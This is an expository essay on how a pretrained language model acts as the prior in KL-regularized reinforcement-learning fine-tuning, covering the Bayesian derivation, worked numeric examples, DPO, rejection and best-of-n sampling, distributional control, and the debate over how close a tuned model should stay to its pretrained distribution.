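# The pretrained language model as the prior for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

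## Two things called a prior

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict a very large body of existing text. In fine-tuning, which many people now call post-training, they adjust the network using example answers, human judgments or automatic checks until it works as an assistant or a programmer. Statisticians call a learner's expectations before it sees new evidence its prior, and its expectations afterward its posterior. Under one common fine-tuning objective, these terms fit language models exactly, with the pretrained model as the prior. But researchers who study neural networks also use "prior" to mean the tendencies a network has before it has processed any text.

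### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (numbers, often billions of them) to make the token that came next in a real document more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes add heavily to the loss.

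Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore treats a language model as a probability distribution over all sequences of tokens. The *pretrained distribution*, written π0, is the model's distribution at the end of pretraining. It is as varied as the text the model was trained on. Given only a question, a pretrained model may answer it or continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

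Developers usually begin to change this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on a far smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the set at about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, and about a million for Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes a response, something assigns it a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available action. Here an action is a whole response to a prompt, so the policy is the language model under training. This is on-policy training because the model learns from responses it produces. Lambert points out a large difference from classical reinforcement learning, where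 the policy starts from random weights and has to discover everything by trial and error. A language model already has a great deal of ability when reinforcement learning begins.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train this reward model and another 31,000 to train the language model against it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the known solution or by running code against its tests. Tülu 3 used RLVR as a small last step on about 10,000 prompts. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, RLVR was the main part of the training method and continued until results on a range of benchmarks levelled off.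 A longer run of reinforcement learning has more opportunity to move a model away from where pretraining left it.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same texts,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under P and its probability under Q. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, though people often call it one, because it violates the triangle inequality and changes when P and Q are swapped.

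The order makes a practical difference. Suppose the pretrained model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and fine-tuning makes it always answer "yes". KL(tuned‖pretrained), which averages over the tuned model's answers, is then log 2 (0.69 nats, or one bit). KL(pretrained‖tuned), which averages over the pretrained model's answers, is infinite because the tuned model gives "no" zero probability. A penalty on KL(tuned‖pretrained) is therefore small when the tuned model drops some of the old answers, but large when it produces text that the pretrained model would almost never have produced.

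Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that accompanies his book, ties the direction to the source of the samples. SFT averages over a fixed dataset, so it minimizes KL(data‖model), the "forward" direction, and the model has to cover everything in the dataset. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own responses, and its usual penalty runs in the "reverse" direction. The full objective is to maximize

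E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π is the model under training, E[r(x)] is its average reward, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy against which the KL penalty is computed. A larger KL coefficient β keeps the model closer to the reference, even when moving away would earn more reward. In practice, the reference is often an SFT checkpoint rather than the raw pretrained model, and many recent recipes for reasoning and tool use omit the penalty.

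### Two levels of learning

Pretraining is itself a learning problem, and text alone does not determine its solution. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. Two learners could give different answers that both fit this evidence. One might offer "3,4 -> 5", assuming that the pattern concerns the number line, and the other might offer "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example.

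*Exactness at Inference* (2026) observes that when a network has more weights than data, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training set exactly and disagree everywhere else. Something besides the data has to select one, and the paper's candidates include the architecture, the optimizer, the scale of the initial weights and the rule for when to stop training. Together these are the *inductive bias*, which *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. The *architectural bias* is the part that comes from the network's design. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, even before training.

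This bias can be written as a prior in the statistician's sense. Developers set a network's weights at random before training. Each random draw of the weights makes the network compute some function f, and the share of draws that yield f is its probability, P(f). *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies networks that take seven binary inputs and return a single yes or no. A wide enough network of this kind can compute any of about 3 × 10³⁸ functions, but random draws produce some of them far more often than others. Training data then eliminate every function inconsistent with them, and Bayes' rule rescales the remaining probabilities. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly, P(f) is the entire inductive bias. Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in many small steps, and the same paper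 acknowledges a dispute over whether SGD adds a bias of its own.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, π0, which serves as its prior. Korbak and colleagues show that if π0 is also the reference model, the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective is a posterior proportional to π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

P(f) is therefore a distribution over functions, while π0 is a distribution over texts. For language, each function is an entire model, a rule for continuing every possible text. Pretraining begins with a distribution over possible models and ends with a single model, which is itself a distribution over texts.

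### The same structure in a coin

A coin has the same two layers, and its probabilities are easy to calculate. Its unknown chance of landing heads, θ, corresponds to the function, and single tosses correspond to texts. A learner starts with a prior over θ, observes ten tosses, and then assigns a probability to heads on the next toss.

Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*, derive the prediction for priors from the beta family, a set of curves over the interval from 0 to 1. With whole-number settings, a Beta(a, b) prior behaves like a−1 virtual heads and b−1 virtual tails, which the learner pools with the real ones:

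P(heads next) = (real heads + virtual heads + 1) / (real tosses + virtual tosses + 2).

The uniform prior, under which every value of θ is equally likely, is Beta(1,1) and has no virtual tosses. Beta(10,10) has nine virtual heads and nine virtual tails, so it represents a fairly firm expectation that the coin is close to fair.

| Prior over θ | Tosses observed | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
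| Uniform | 9 heads, 1 tail | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 |
| Uniform | 1 head, 9 tails | 2/12 ≈ 0.17 |
| Beta(10,10) | 9 heads, 1 tail | 19/30 ≈ 0.63 |

The difference between 10/12 and 2/12 comes only from the data, and the difference between 10/12 and 19/30 comes only from the learner's bias. If only two texts were possible, the beta curve would be a language model's inductive bias, the tosses its pretraining corpus, and the last column its pretrained distribution.

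More data shrink the influence of the prior. After 900 heads and 100 tails, the uniform prior gives 0.899 and Beta(10,10) gives 0.892. The coin is an unusually easy case, though, because it has one unknown and every toss bears on it. A language model has billions of weights, and its users will type prompts unlike anything in its corpus. Language models often train on more tokens than they have weights, so the argument in *Exactness at Inference* does not carry over to them unchanged. But even trillions of tokens don't cover every prompt, and a model's responses to the prompts they miss can still depend on its inductive bias.

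Suppose that fine-tuning in this example rewards tails, multiplying its weight by five before the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A learner that gave heads a probability of 10/12 now gives it 1/2, and one that gave it 19/30 now gives it 19/74, or about 0.26. The calculation uses only the predicted probabilities, regardless of whether they came from the tosses or from the beta curve.

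### Why the two are easy to confuse

Both the training text and the model's inductive bias shape the pretrained distribution, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from its probabilities alone. For example, a learner with a Beta(10,2) prior that has seen no coin tosses predicts heads with probability 10/12, and so does a learner that started with a uniform prior and saw nine heads and one tail.

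To separate what the training text contributes from what the network's design contributes, researchers have to follow training as it happens or repeat it with something changed. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) follows one simple part of π0, the unigram prior, which is the probability of each token based on its frequency alone. Trained models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families all encode it along a single internal direction. In Pythia, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, the encoding is close to absent at initialization and appears within a few thousand steps, so the frequencies must have come from the text. The network's design may well partly explain why networks store them so compactly.

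The term "training data" can also cause confusion because it refers to different things at different stages. Inductive bias is everything other than the training data that shapes what a model learns. During pretraining, the training data is the corpus. During fine-tuning, it is the example answers or scored responses, so the pretrained weights are part of the inductive bias, even though they were learned mostly from text. Similarly, Griffiths and colleagues argue that a Bayesian account of the mind requires prior knowledge, but that this knowledge need not be innate because people can acquire it from earlier data.

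Starting weights can matter a great deal. Bencomo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which a network needed roughly 20,000 examples to learn a new linguistic rule, while the same architecture needed only 100 when its starting weights had first been tuned on related tasks. Some researchers now create such biases deliberately. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes models that train on formal grammars, cellular automata, piano music or protein sequences before they train on any language. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) trains only on synthetic "languages", with a new one for every sequence, and can then predict natural language from context despite having seen none in training. These experiments changed the bias through data, without changing the network's design.

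In the coin example, two learners can differ in such a bias even when their predictions are identical. Beta(10,2) and Beta(100,20) both give heads a probability of 10/12. After ten tails in a row, the Beta(10,2) learner's probability of heads drops to 10/22, below one half, while the Beta(100,20) learner's drops only to 100/130, or 0.77.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch. The claim "the model's own bias decided the outcome" could therefore express either of two nearly opposite theories. It may mean that the architecture determined the outcome regardless of the corpus, or that the corpus determined it through the pretrained weights.

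### What shapes the finished model

There are three rival answers to which of these shapes a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. The coin example suggests a clean test would change the text, the reward or the network while holding the other two fixed, and check whether the behaviour changes. Few experiments on large models come close to that.

One thing called a prior is the pretraining data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns from this text to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

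Another is the reward. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning eventually uses more compute than pretraining and distorts the character that pretraining supplied.

The remaining answer is the network itself. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) reports that SGD arrives at particular functions about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the same data would. It attributes networks' generalization to a built-in bias towards simple functions in the map from weights to functions. That result concerns how networks generalize from their training data, so applying it to a fine-tuned language model is an extrapolation.

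## KL-regularized fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

The claim that a pretrained model acts as a prior rests on a few lines of algebra. Korbak and colleagues consider a language model π that starts as a copy of the pretrained model π0 and then trains to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π0).

This is the KL-penalized objective with π0 itself as the reference model. Every probability is conditional on a prompt, which the notation leaves out.

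### From the objective to the target

Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives the highest-reward response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they point out that a better reward would not prevent it. Even with a perfect measure of human preference, average reward is greatest when the model produces only the highest-scoring response.

The penalty changes the solution. To find the new one, write both terms as a single sum over responses:

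J(π) = Σ π(x) · [ r(x) − β · log( π(x) / π0(x) ) ].

The reward r(x) equals β · log exp(r(x)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / [ π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) ] ).

This is almost a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the quantities in square brackets do not add up to one, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β), gives a distribution:

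π*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Replacing the square brackets with Z·π*(x) then gives

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z.

Neither β nor Z depends on π, so maximizing J, the reward minus the KL penalty, is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π*), the divergence from the posterior target π*. J reaches its maximum, β·log Z, when this divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The penalty uses a different divergence, KL(π‖π0), which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

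The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis) and divides by a total so that the results sum to one. In the formula, π0 takes the place of the prior and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

The total Z is usually impossible to compute because it has too many terms. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ continuations. One method statisticians use for such sums is variational inference. They choose a family of manageable distributions and adjust its parameters until one member is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the posterior they cannot compute. In fine-tuning, the family consists of every distribution the network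 can produce by changing its weights. J/β never exceeds log Z, which is why statisticians call such an expression an evidence lower bound.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The pretrained model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the answer with the highest reward is the least likely.

| Answer | Reward | Pretrained model | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 |
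|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Uncommon | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Rare | 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Average reward | | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.81 |
| KL from the pretrained model (nats) | | 0 | 0.12 | 3.7 |

At β = 1, the three products π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) are 0.90 × 1, 0.09 × 2.72 and 0.01 × 7.39. They sum to Z = 1.22, and dividing each by Z gives the fourth column. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the rare answer gets about 84% of the probability.

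Even then, the target gives some probability to the other two answers. A model that always gave the rare answer would get the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the pretrained model would be log 100, or 4.6 nats. Its score at β = 0.25 would therefore be 2 − 0.25 × 4.6 = 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the target.

The role of β is easiest to see in the odds between two answers a and b, because Z cancels:

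π*(a)/π*(b) = π0(a)/π0(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β ).

One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25. In effect, β is the number of points of reward that justify one nat of movement. The rare answer starts 90 to 1 behind the common one and becomes equally likely when β falls to 2/log 90, about 0.44.

Adding 100 points to every reward would change only Z. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as halving β, so a published value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by shifting and scaling their reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on samples from the reference model.

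When β is very large, the optimal policy is almost the same as the pretrained distribution. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward answer. If several answers tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their pretrained probabilities.

If the pretrained model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward, because the formula multiplies the reward term by the prior. Ordinary language models never output an exact zero, but some of their probabilities are small enough to have a similar effect. An answer that starts at 10⁻²⁰ needs a reward advantage of 46β points to become as likely as one that starts near certainty. At β = 0.1 that is only 4.6 points, but a training run that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never produce the answer and so never observe its reward.

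### Where the formula came from

Korbak and colleagues took their derivation from a framework called control as inference. The standard tutorial is Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine considers an agent that takes a series of actions and adds an imaginary yes/no variable to each step, recording whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is exp(reward). If we assume that every step was optimal and infer what the agent probably did, each series of actions is weighted by the exponential of its total reward. Levine concedes that this definition may at first look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice". It also requires rewards of zero or less, because a probability cannot exceed one, but subtracting the maximum reward from all rewards meets this requirement.

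In Levine's basic version the prior over actions is uniform, so the method rewards an agent for spreading probability over many actions. Replacing the uniform prior with a trained model gives KL-control. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) did this in *Sequence Tutor*, before large language models existed. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies, froze one copy as a "prior policy", and tuned another with rewards for following rules of music theory. They applied the same method to molecules written as strings of characters, where a network trained only on data often wrote strings that described no possible molecule. In both cases they wanted to correct certain faults and keep the rest of what the network had learned.

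Their paper also considers an alternative, adding the logarithm of the prior probability to the reward and maximizing the sum. The optimal policy is then deterministic, even though the objective includes the prior. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the sums are −0.11, −1.41 and −2.61, so the policy would always give the common answer, whereas the posterior target gives it 74% of the time. A KL penalty also includes the model's own log-probability with a minus sign, which rewards the model for spreading probability across answers.

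Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using rewards learned from human choices. They subtracted β·log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) from the score of each sample to keep outputs varied and within the range where the reward model had been trained. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, since the human judges rated only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Three years later, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for the penalty was still not widely understood, and showed that the penalty and these effects all follow from one choice of target distribution.

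### Several routes to one target

Every method for reaching π* must work without computing Z, which is intractable. In reinforcement learning, Z appears in the constant β·log Z, which does not affect the gradient.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) removes Z by subtraction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin by solving the formula for the target for the reward:

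r(x) = β · log( π*(x) / π_ref(x) ) + β · log Z.

The reward can therefore be recovered, up to a constant, from the optimal policy and the prior. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the log ratios of the optimal policy's probabilities to the prior's are −0.20, 0.80 and 1.80, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z = 0.20.

The other ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which a person prefers response a to response b with probability

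P(a over b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Since only the difference between the rewards counts, substituting the expression for r(x) makes the two copies of β·log Z cancel. What remains is the probability of a human choice written in terms of the policy and the reference model alone. DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

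loss = −log σ( β·log( π(w)/π_ref(w) ) − β·log( π(l)/π_ref(l) ) )

over pairs in which people preferred the response w to the response l. When training begins, π equals π_ref, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2. Each step then raises the probability of w relative to l, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. They also prove that every reward function consistent with Bradley–Terry has a policy that represents it, up to a constant for each prompt, so in principle the shortcut loses nothing.

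The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred response w and the rejected response l, so it can decrease even when both become less probable. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with l's probability falling further. The lost probability then goes to responses that appear in no pair in the finite dataset, about which people expressed no preference. In addition, if each pair has a single verdict, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it, whatever the value of β. The data must contain disagreement at the rates that Bradley–Terry predicts for β to set the gap at its intended size.

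*Rejection sampling*, an older statistical method, draws from π* exactly. It takes a response from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward available. Otherwise it discards the response and draws another. At β = 1, the example's rare answer is always kept, the uncommon one 37% of the time and the common one 14%, so about one draw in six is kept overall. At β = 0.25, only one in 84 is kept. Exact sampling therefore takes many more draws when β is low and the reward is meant to dominate.

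In language-model work, "rejection sampling" usually refers to a looser procedure. Lambert describes developers generating perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, keeping those that a reward model scores highest, and running supervised fine-tuning on them. *Best-of-n sampling* also generates and ranks responses, but it returns the top one to the user without changing the model's weights.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size, so in general it cannot reproduce π*, though it can come close. In the example, the best of three draws has probabilities of 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03, close to the β = 1 target. Because a response has only n chances to appear, best-of-n can multiply its probability by at most n, and the KL divergence from the reference model can be at most log n. Giving the rare answer the 0.84 probability it has at β = 0.25 takes about 180 draws. With that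 many draws, the common answer has a probability below one in a hundred million, compared with 3% under the target. Real tasks may stop benefiting sooner. On a dialogue benchmark, Rafailov and colleagues saw no further improvement beyond 128 draws.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced *distributional control* in 2021. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) explains that this method begins by writing down the target, whereas the target in RLHF is implicit and depends on the choice of β. The requirement may apply to each text, such as containing no curse words, or to the outputs as a whole, such as having half of all generated biographies describe women. For a requirement on the outputs as a whole, the target is again π0 multiplied by an exponential, but the requirement determines the strength of the exponential. In the three-answer example, requiring an average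 reward of exactly 1 gives β = 0.44.

Distributional control then minimizes KL(π*‖π), whereas reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π‖π*). If the network can represent π* exactly, both divergences reach their minimum of zero at π = π*, so the order makes no difference. If it cannot, the order can determine which approximation is selected. Suppose that the target splits its probability equally between two good answers, and that the network can represent only two approximations. Model A always gives the first good answer. Model B gives each good answer 20% of the time and nonsense the remaining 60%. Reinforcement learning selects A, because KL(π‖π*) is 0.69 nats for A and infinite for B. KL(π*‖π) is infinite for A and 0.92 nats for B, so distributional control selects B.

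Averaging over π* requires samples from π*, which nobody can draw directly. The usual solution is to sample from another model and weight the samples to correct for the difference. IBM Research's *BRAIn*, presented in 2024, samples several responses to a prompt and weights each by its target probability divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Dividing these weights by their sum cancels the unknown Z, which is the same in every weight. The policy then trains on the weighted responses, with a correction that reduces noise in the training signal. IBM Research shows that the DPO loss is a special case of this procedure and reports that the full version significantly outperformed DPO on dialogue and summarization.

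Korbak and colleagues use these related methods to argue that the divergence explains RLHF's success and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that maximizing reward without a divergence from a target leads to collapse, while minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning gives results comparable with RLHF. The comparison shows that the choice of target can be separated from the choice of algorithm. However, the claim about collapse concerns the optimum, and many later reasoning models were trained without a divergence penalty and remained usable.

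### How Bayesian the update is

The update is exactly Bayesian when a filter accepts some responses and rejects the rest. The target is then π0(x)·b(x)/Z, where b(x) is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, and Z is the probability that a response sampled from π0 is accepted. This is the conditional probability of x given that it is accepted. For example, if one response in 20 contains a curse word, removing those responses multiplies the probability of every other response by 1/0.95. The KL divergence from the original model is log(1/0.95), about 0.05 nats.

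The automatic checkers used in RLVR mark each answer right or wrong, but a KL penalty with β above zero only approximates conditioning the model on a correct answer. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0. At β = 0.25, answers drawn from the target distribution are correct 86% of the time. This share approaches 100% as β approaches zero, and the correct answers keep their original proportions to one another.

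For graded rewards, exp(r(x)/β) is a likelihood only if we posit an event whose probability it gives, and Levine posits "optimality" for this purpose. Korbak and colleagues give an example with a natural event. If r(x) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the target is the model's distribution over texts given that they are inoffensive. At β = 0.25, the formula raises that probability to the fourth power. This increases the odds of a text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive, relative to one with a 50% chance, by a factor of 10.5, whereas a single verdict would justify a factor of 1.8. The result would be the right posterior if four independent judges had approved the text, but the developer has only one classifier's verdict.

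Rewards learned from comparisons could also supply likelihoods other than the exponential. For example, one could condition on a response beating a typical rival. In the three-answer example, with a rival whose reward is 1, the Bradley–Terry chances of winning are 27%, 50% and 73%. The posterior is then 0.82, 0.15 and 0.02, which is noticeably closer to the pretrained model than the β = 1 target is. The exponential corresponds to beating a rival so strong that every response nearly always loses. IBM Research's slides qualify the likelihood reading with "under certain assumptions", and Korbak and colleagues call exponentiation the standard approach but note that there are others.

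In the coin example, more tosses automatically reduced the influence of the prior, but here only the developer's choice of β changes how much weight the reward has against the prior. Ziegler and colleagues trained style models on 5,000 and on 20,000 human comparisons and scaled the resulting rewards to the same variance. The extra comparisons could make the reward more accurate, but at a given β they did not give it more weight. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) raises a related issue for the general framework. Reinforcement learning involves statistical inference because the system to be controlled is unknown, and the paper proposes a modification called K-learning as a more principled treatment of that inference.

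Finally, the algebra does not dictate which factor is the prior. Levine points out that a non-uniform prior can always move into the reward. Applied to language models, the objective becomes

J(π) = E[ r(x) + β·log π0(x) ] + β · (entropy of π),

where entropy measures how widely π spreads its probability. On this reading the prior is uniform, and the pretrained model is a second reward that scores text for being typical. Both descriptions have the same optimum. Calling π0 the prior is natural because it comes first and is already a probability distribution, but the objective alone does not require it.

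At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, two responses to a prompt that earn the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. An experiment can check this. If a model used one phrasing of an answer four times as often as another before fine-tuning, it should still do so afterward, provided both phrasings earn the same reward.

### When the equivalence holds

The result describes the policy that maximizes the objective, but a training run may not reach it. For a given reward and β, the optimal policy has exactly one KL divergence from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so they cannot all have reached the optimum. For some experiments, they instead chose a target divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% at each update to stay near it.

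In a cleaner demonstration, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a classifier as the true reward, and measured reward and KL divergence throughout 22 runs. DPO achieved more reward than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. The two algorithms have the same family of targets, so PPO must have fallen short of them. However, Lambert cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO.

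The theory also describes only the end point of training, not the path to it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it did not explain why average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues had reported in 2022. In the simple case where the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the targets do follow such a curve, and the gain in average reward is exactly s·√(2·KL). But each point on that curve is the optimum for a different value of β, whereas Bai and colleagues tracked models partway through training.

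Korbak's thesis says that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit", which is all the algebra proves. The thesis distinguishes this from a stronger conjecture by Hubinger and colleagues that the models RLHF produces in practice are best understood as conditional versions of the pretrained model.

A second condition is that the network can represent the target. The formula adjusts the probability of each complete response separately, but changing a network's weights affects all its responses at once, and there may be no setting of the weights that gives exactly the required distribution. Training also covers a limited set of prompts. The objective specifies a target only for those prompts, and the model's behaviour on others depends on how the network generalizes. The target depends on the network only through the reference model's probabilities, so the inductive bias of the weights affects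 the result through what the network can represent and how it generalizes.

Treating fine-tuning as conditioning requires one more assumption when a model does more than write a single reply. Levine shows that inference is exact only when the agent's actions fully determine what happens next. Text generation meets this requirement, as Jaques and colleagues observed, because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. Tool outputs and user replies violate it. Suppose that one action earns 1 point for certain, while another earns 5 points with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, and that the prior gives both actions equal probability. Conditioning on success at β = 1 favours the gamble by nearly 6 to 1, because it also raises the probability of the lucky outcome. The KL-penalized objective uses each action's expected reward and favours the safe action by about 1.6 to 1. Levine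 gets the second result by holding the environment's probabilities fixed, which makes the inference approximate.

The last condition is that the prior is π_ref, since the target is proportional to it, and π_ref is often an SFT checkpoint rather than the raw pretrained model π0. For their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books and sharpened its probabilities, making likely tokens likelier, before using it as the reference. Supervised fine-tuning of this sort is not a Bayesian update of π0 in the sense derived above. Its objective does not penalize distance from π0, and its exact optimum is the distribution of the example responses, regardless of where training starts. The pretrained model influences the result only because the network starts from its weights and training stops before the optimum.

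Changing the reference model between rounds of fine-tuning also changes the prior. Korbak describes alignment as a continual process in which today's posterior becomes tomorrow's prior. The formula supports this: if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the exponential reward factors multiply and the evidence accumulates. If a later round returns to the original reference and uses only a new reward, its optimum does not depend on the earlier reward. Repeating the same reward while updating the reference each time has the same effect as lowering β. Four rounds at β = 1 lead to the same target as one round at β = 0.25, so in the three-answer example the common answer falls from 0.90 to 0.03 even though every round used the milder setting.

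## Why stay close to the pretrained model at all

A developer can set β to any value, including zero, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer one. In 2022, researchers commenting on Korbak's forum post about the Bayesian result argued over how much of the pretrained distribution a finished model should keep. Korbak and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wanted the model to remain an updated version of the original predictor. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, accepted the mathematics but regarded closeness to web text as a shortcut that better rewards would eventually replace.

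### Distribution collapse

Korbak's argument starts with what happens to a model trained on reward alone. His example was an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which a text earned 1 point if it contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences contain the word, and repeating it earned nothing extra, but the model still converged on a very narrow set of outputs that repeated it as often as possible. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023) recounts a story from Christiano about an OpenAI model that was trained with a reward for positive sentiment and ended up answering every prompt with a description of a wedding party.

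Korbak wrote that "the optimal policy itself is the problem", rather than poor exploration, because always giving the single highest-scoring text maximizes average reward.

That argument explains the wedding parties better than the Paris example. Every sentence containing "Paris" gets the top score, so a model that wrote varied sentences about the city would have earned the same reward. The objective allows collapse but doesn't require it, so the training algorithm must have contributed. Later work supports this suspicion. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that many standard algorithms reduce the variety of a model's outputs as a side effect of training. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also points to the update rule, and proposes one that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

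A KL penalty changes the optimum in both cases. Under the posterior formula, the sentences about Paris would keep their pretrained proportions to one another. But if the algorithm causes much of the collapse, a better algorithm could preserve some variety without a penalty. We would then need other reasons to stay close to the pretrained model.

### What the pretrained text supplies

Christiano asked why anyone would treat the distribution of web text as fundamental. Korbak replied that the distribution might have value of its own, because web text contains human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values. If it already roughly matches what people want, aligning a model divides into learning that distribution and learning how to warp it. Korbak thought the warping would be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, because the reward model would only have to score texts that resemble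 web text. He added that a good Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly and should keep some prior.

Adding a fourth answer to the three-answer example shows the benefit of the penalty. Suppose this answer is a string of gibberish that has a probability of one in a billion under the pretrained model, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 5. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always writes the gibberish. At β = 1, the target produces it about once in eight million responses, and at β = 0.25, about 1.3% of the time. The protection fades quickly as β falls further, and at β = 0.2 the gibberish has a probability of 23%.

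The prior is a much better guide to whether a text is something people would write than to whether it is true or kind. It gives gibberish very little probability because people almost never write it. But people often write fluent falsehoods and flattery, so the pretrained model gives these plenty of probability, and the prior does little to counteract a reward model that scores them highly. Korbak presented the match between web text and human preferences as a supposition, and his post began with the offensiveness, bias and dishonesty that models pick up from their training data.

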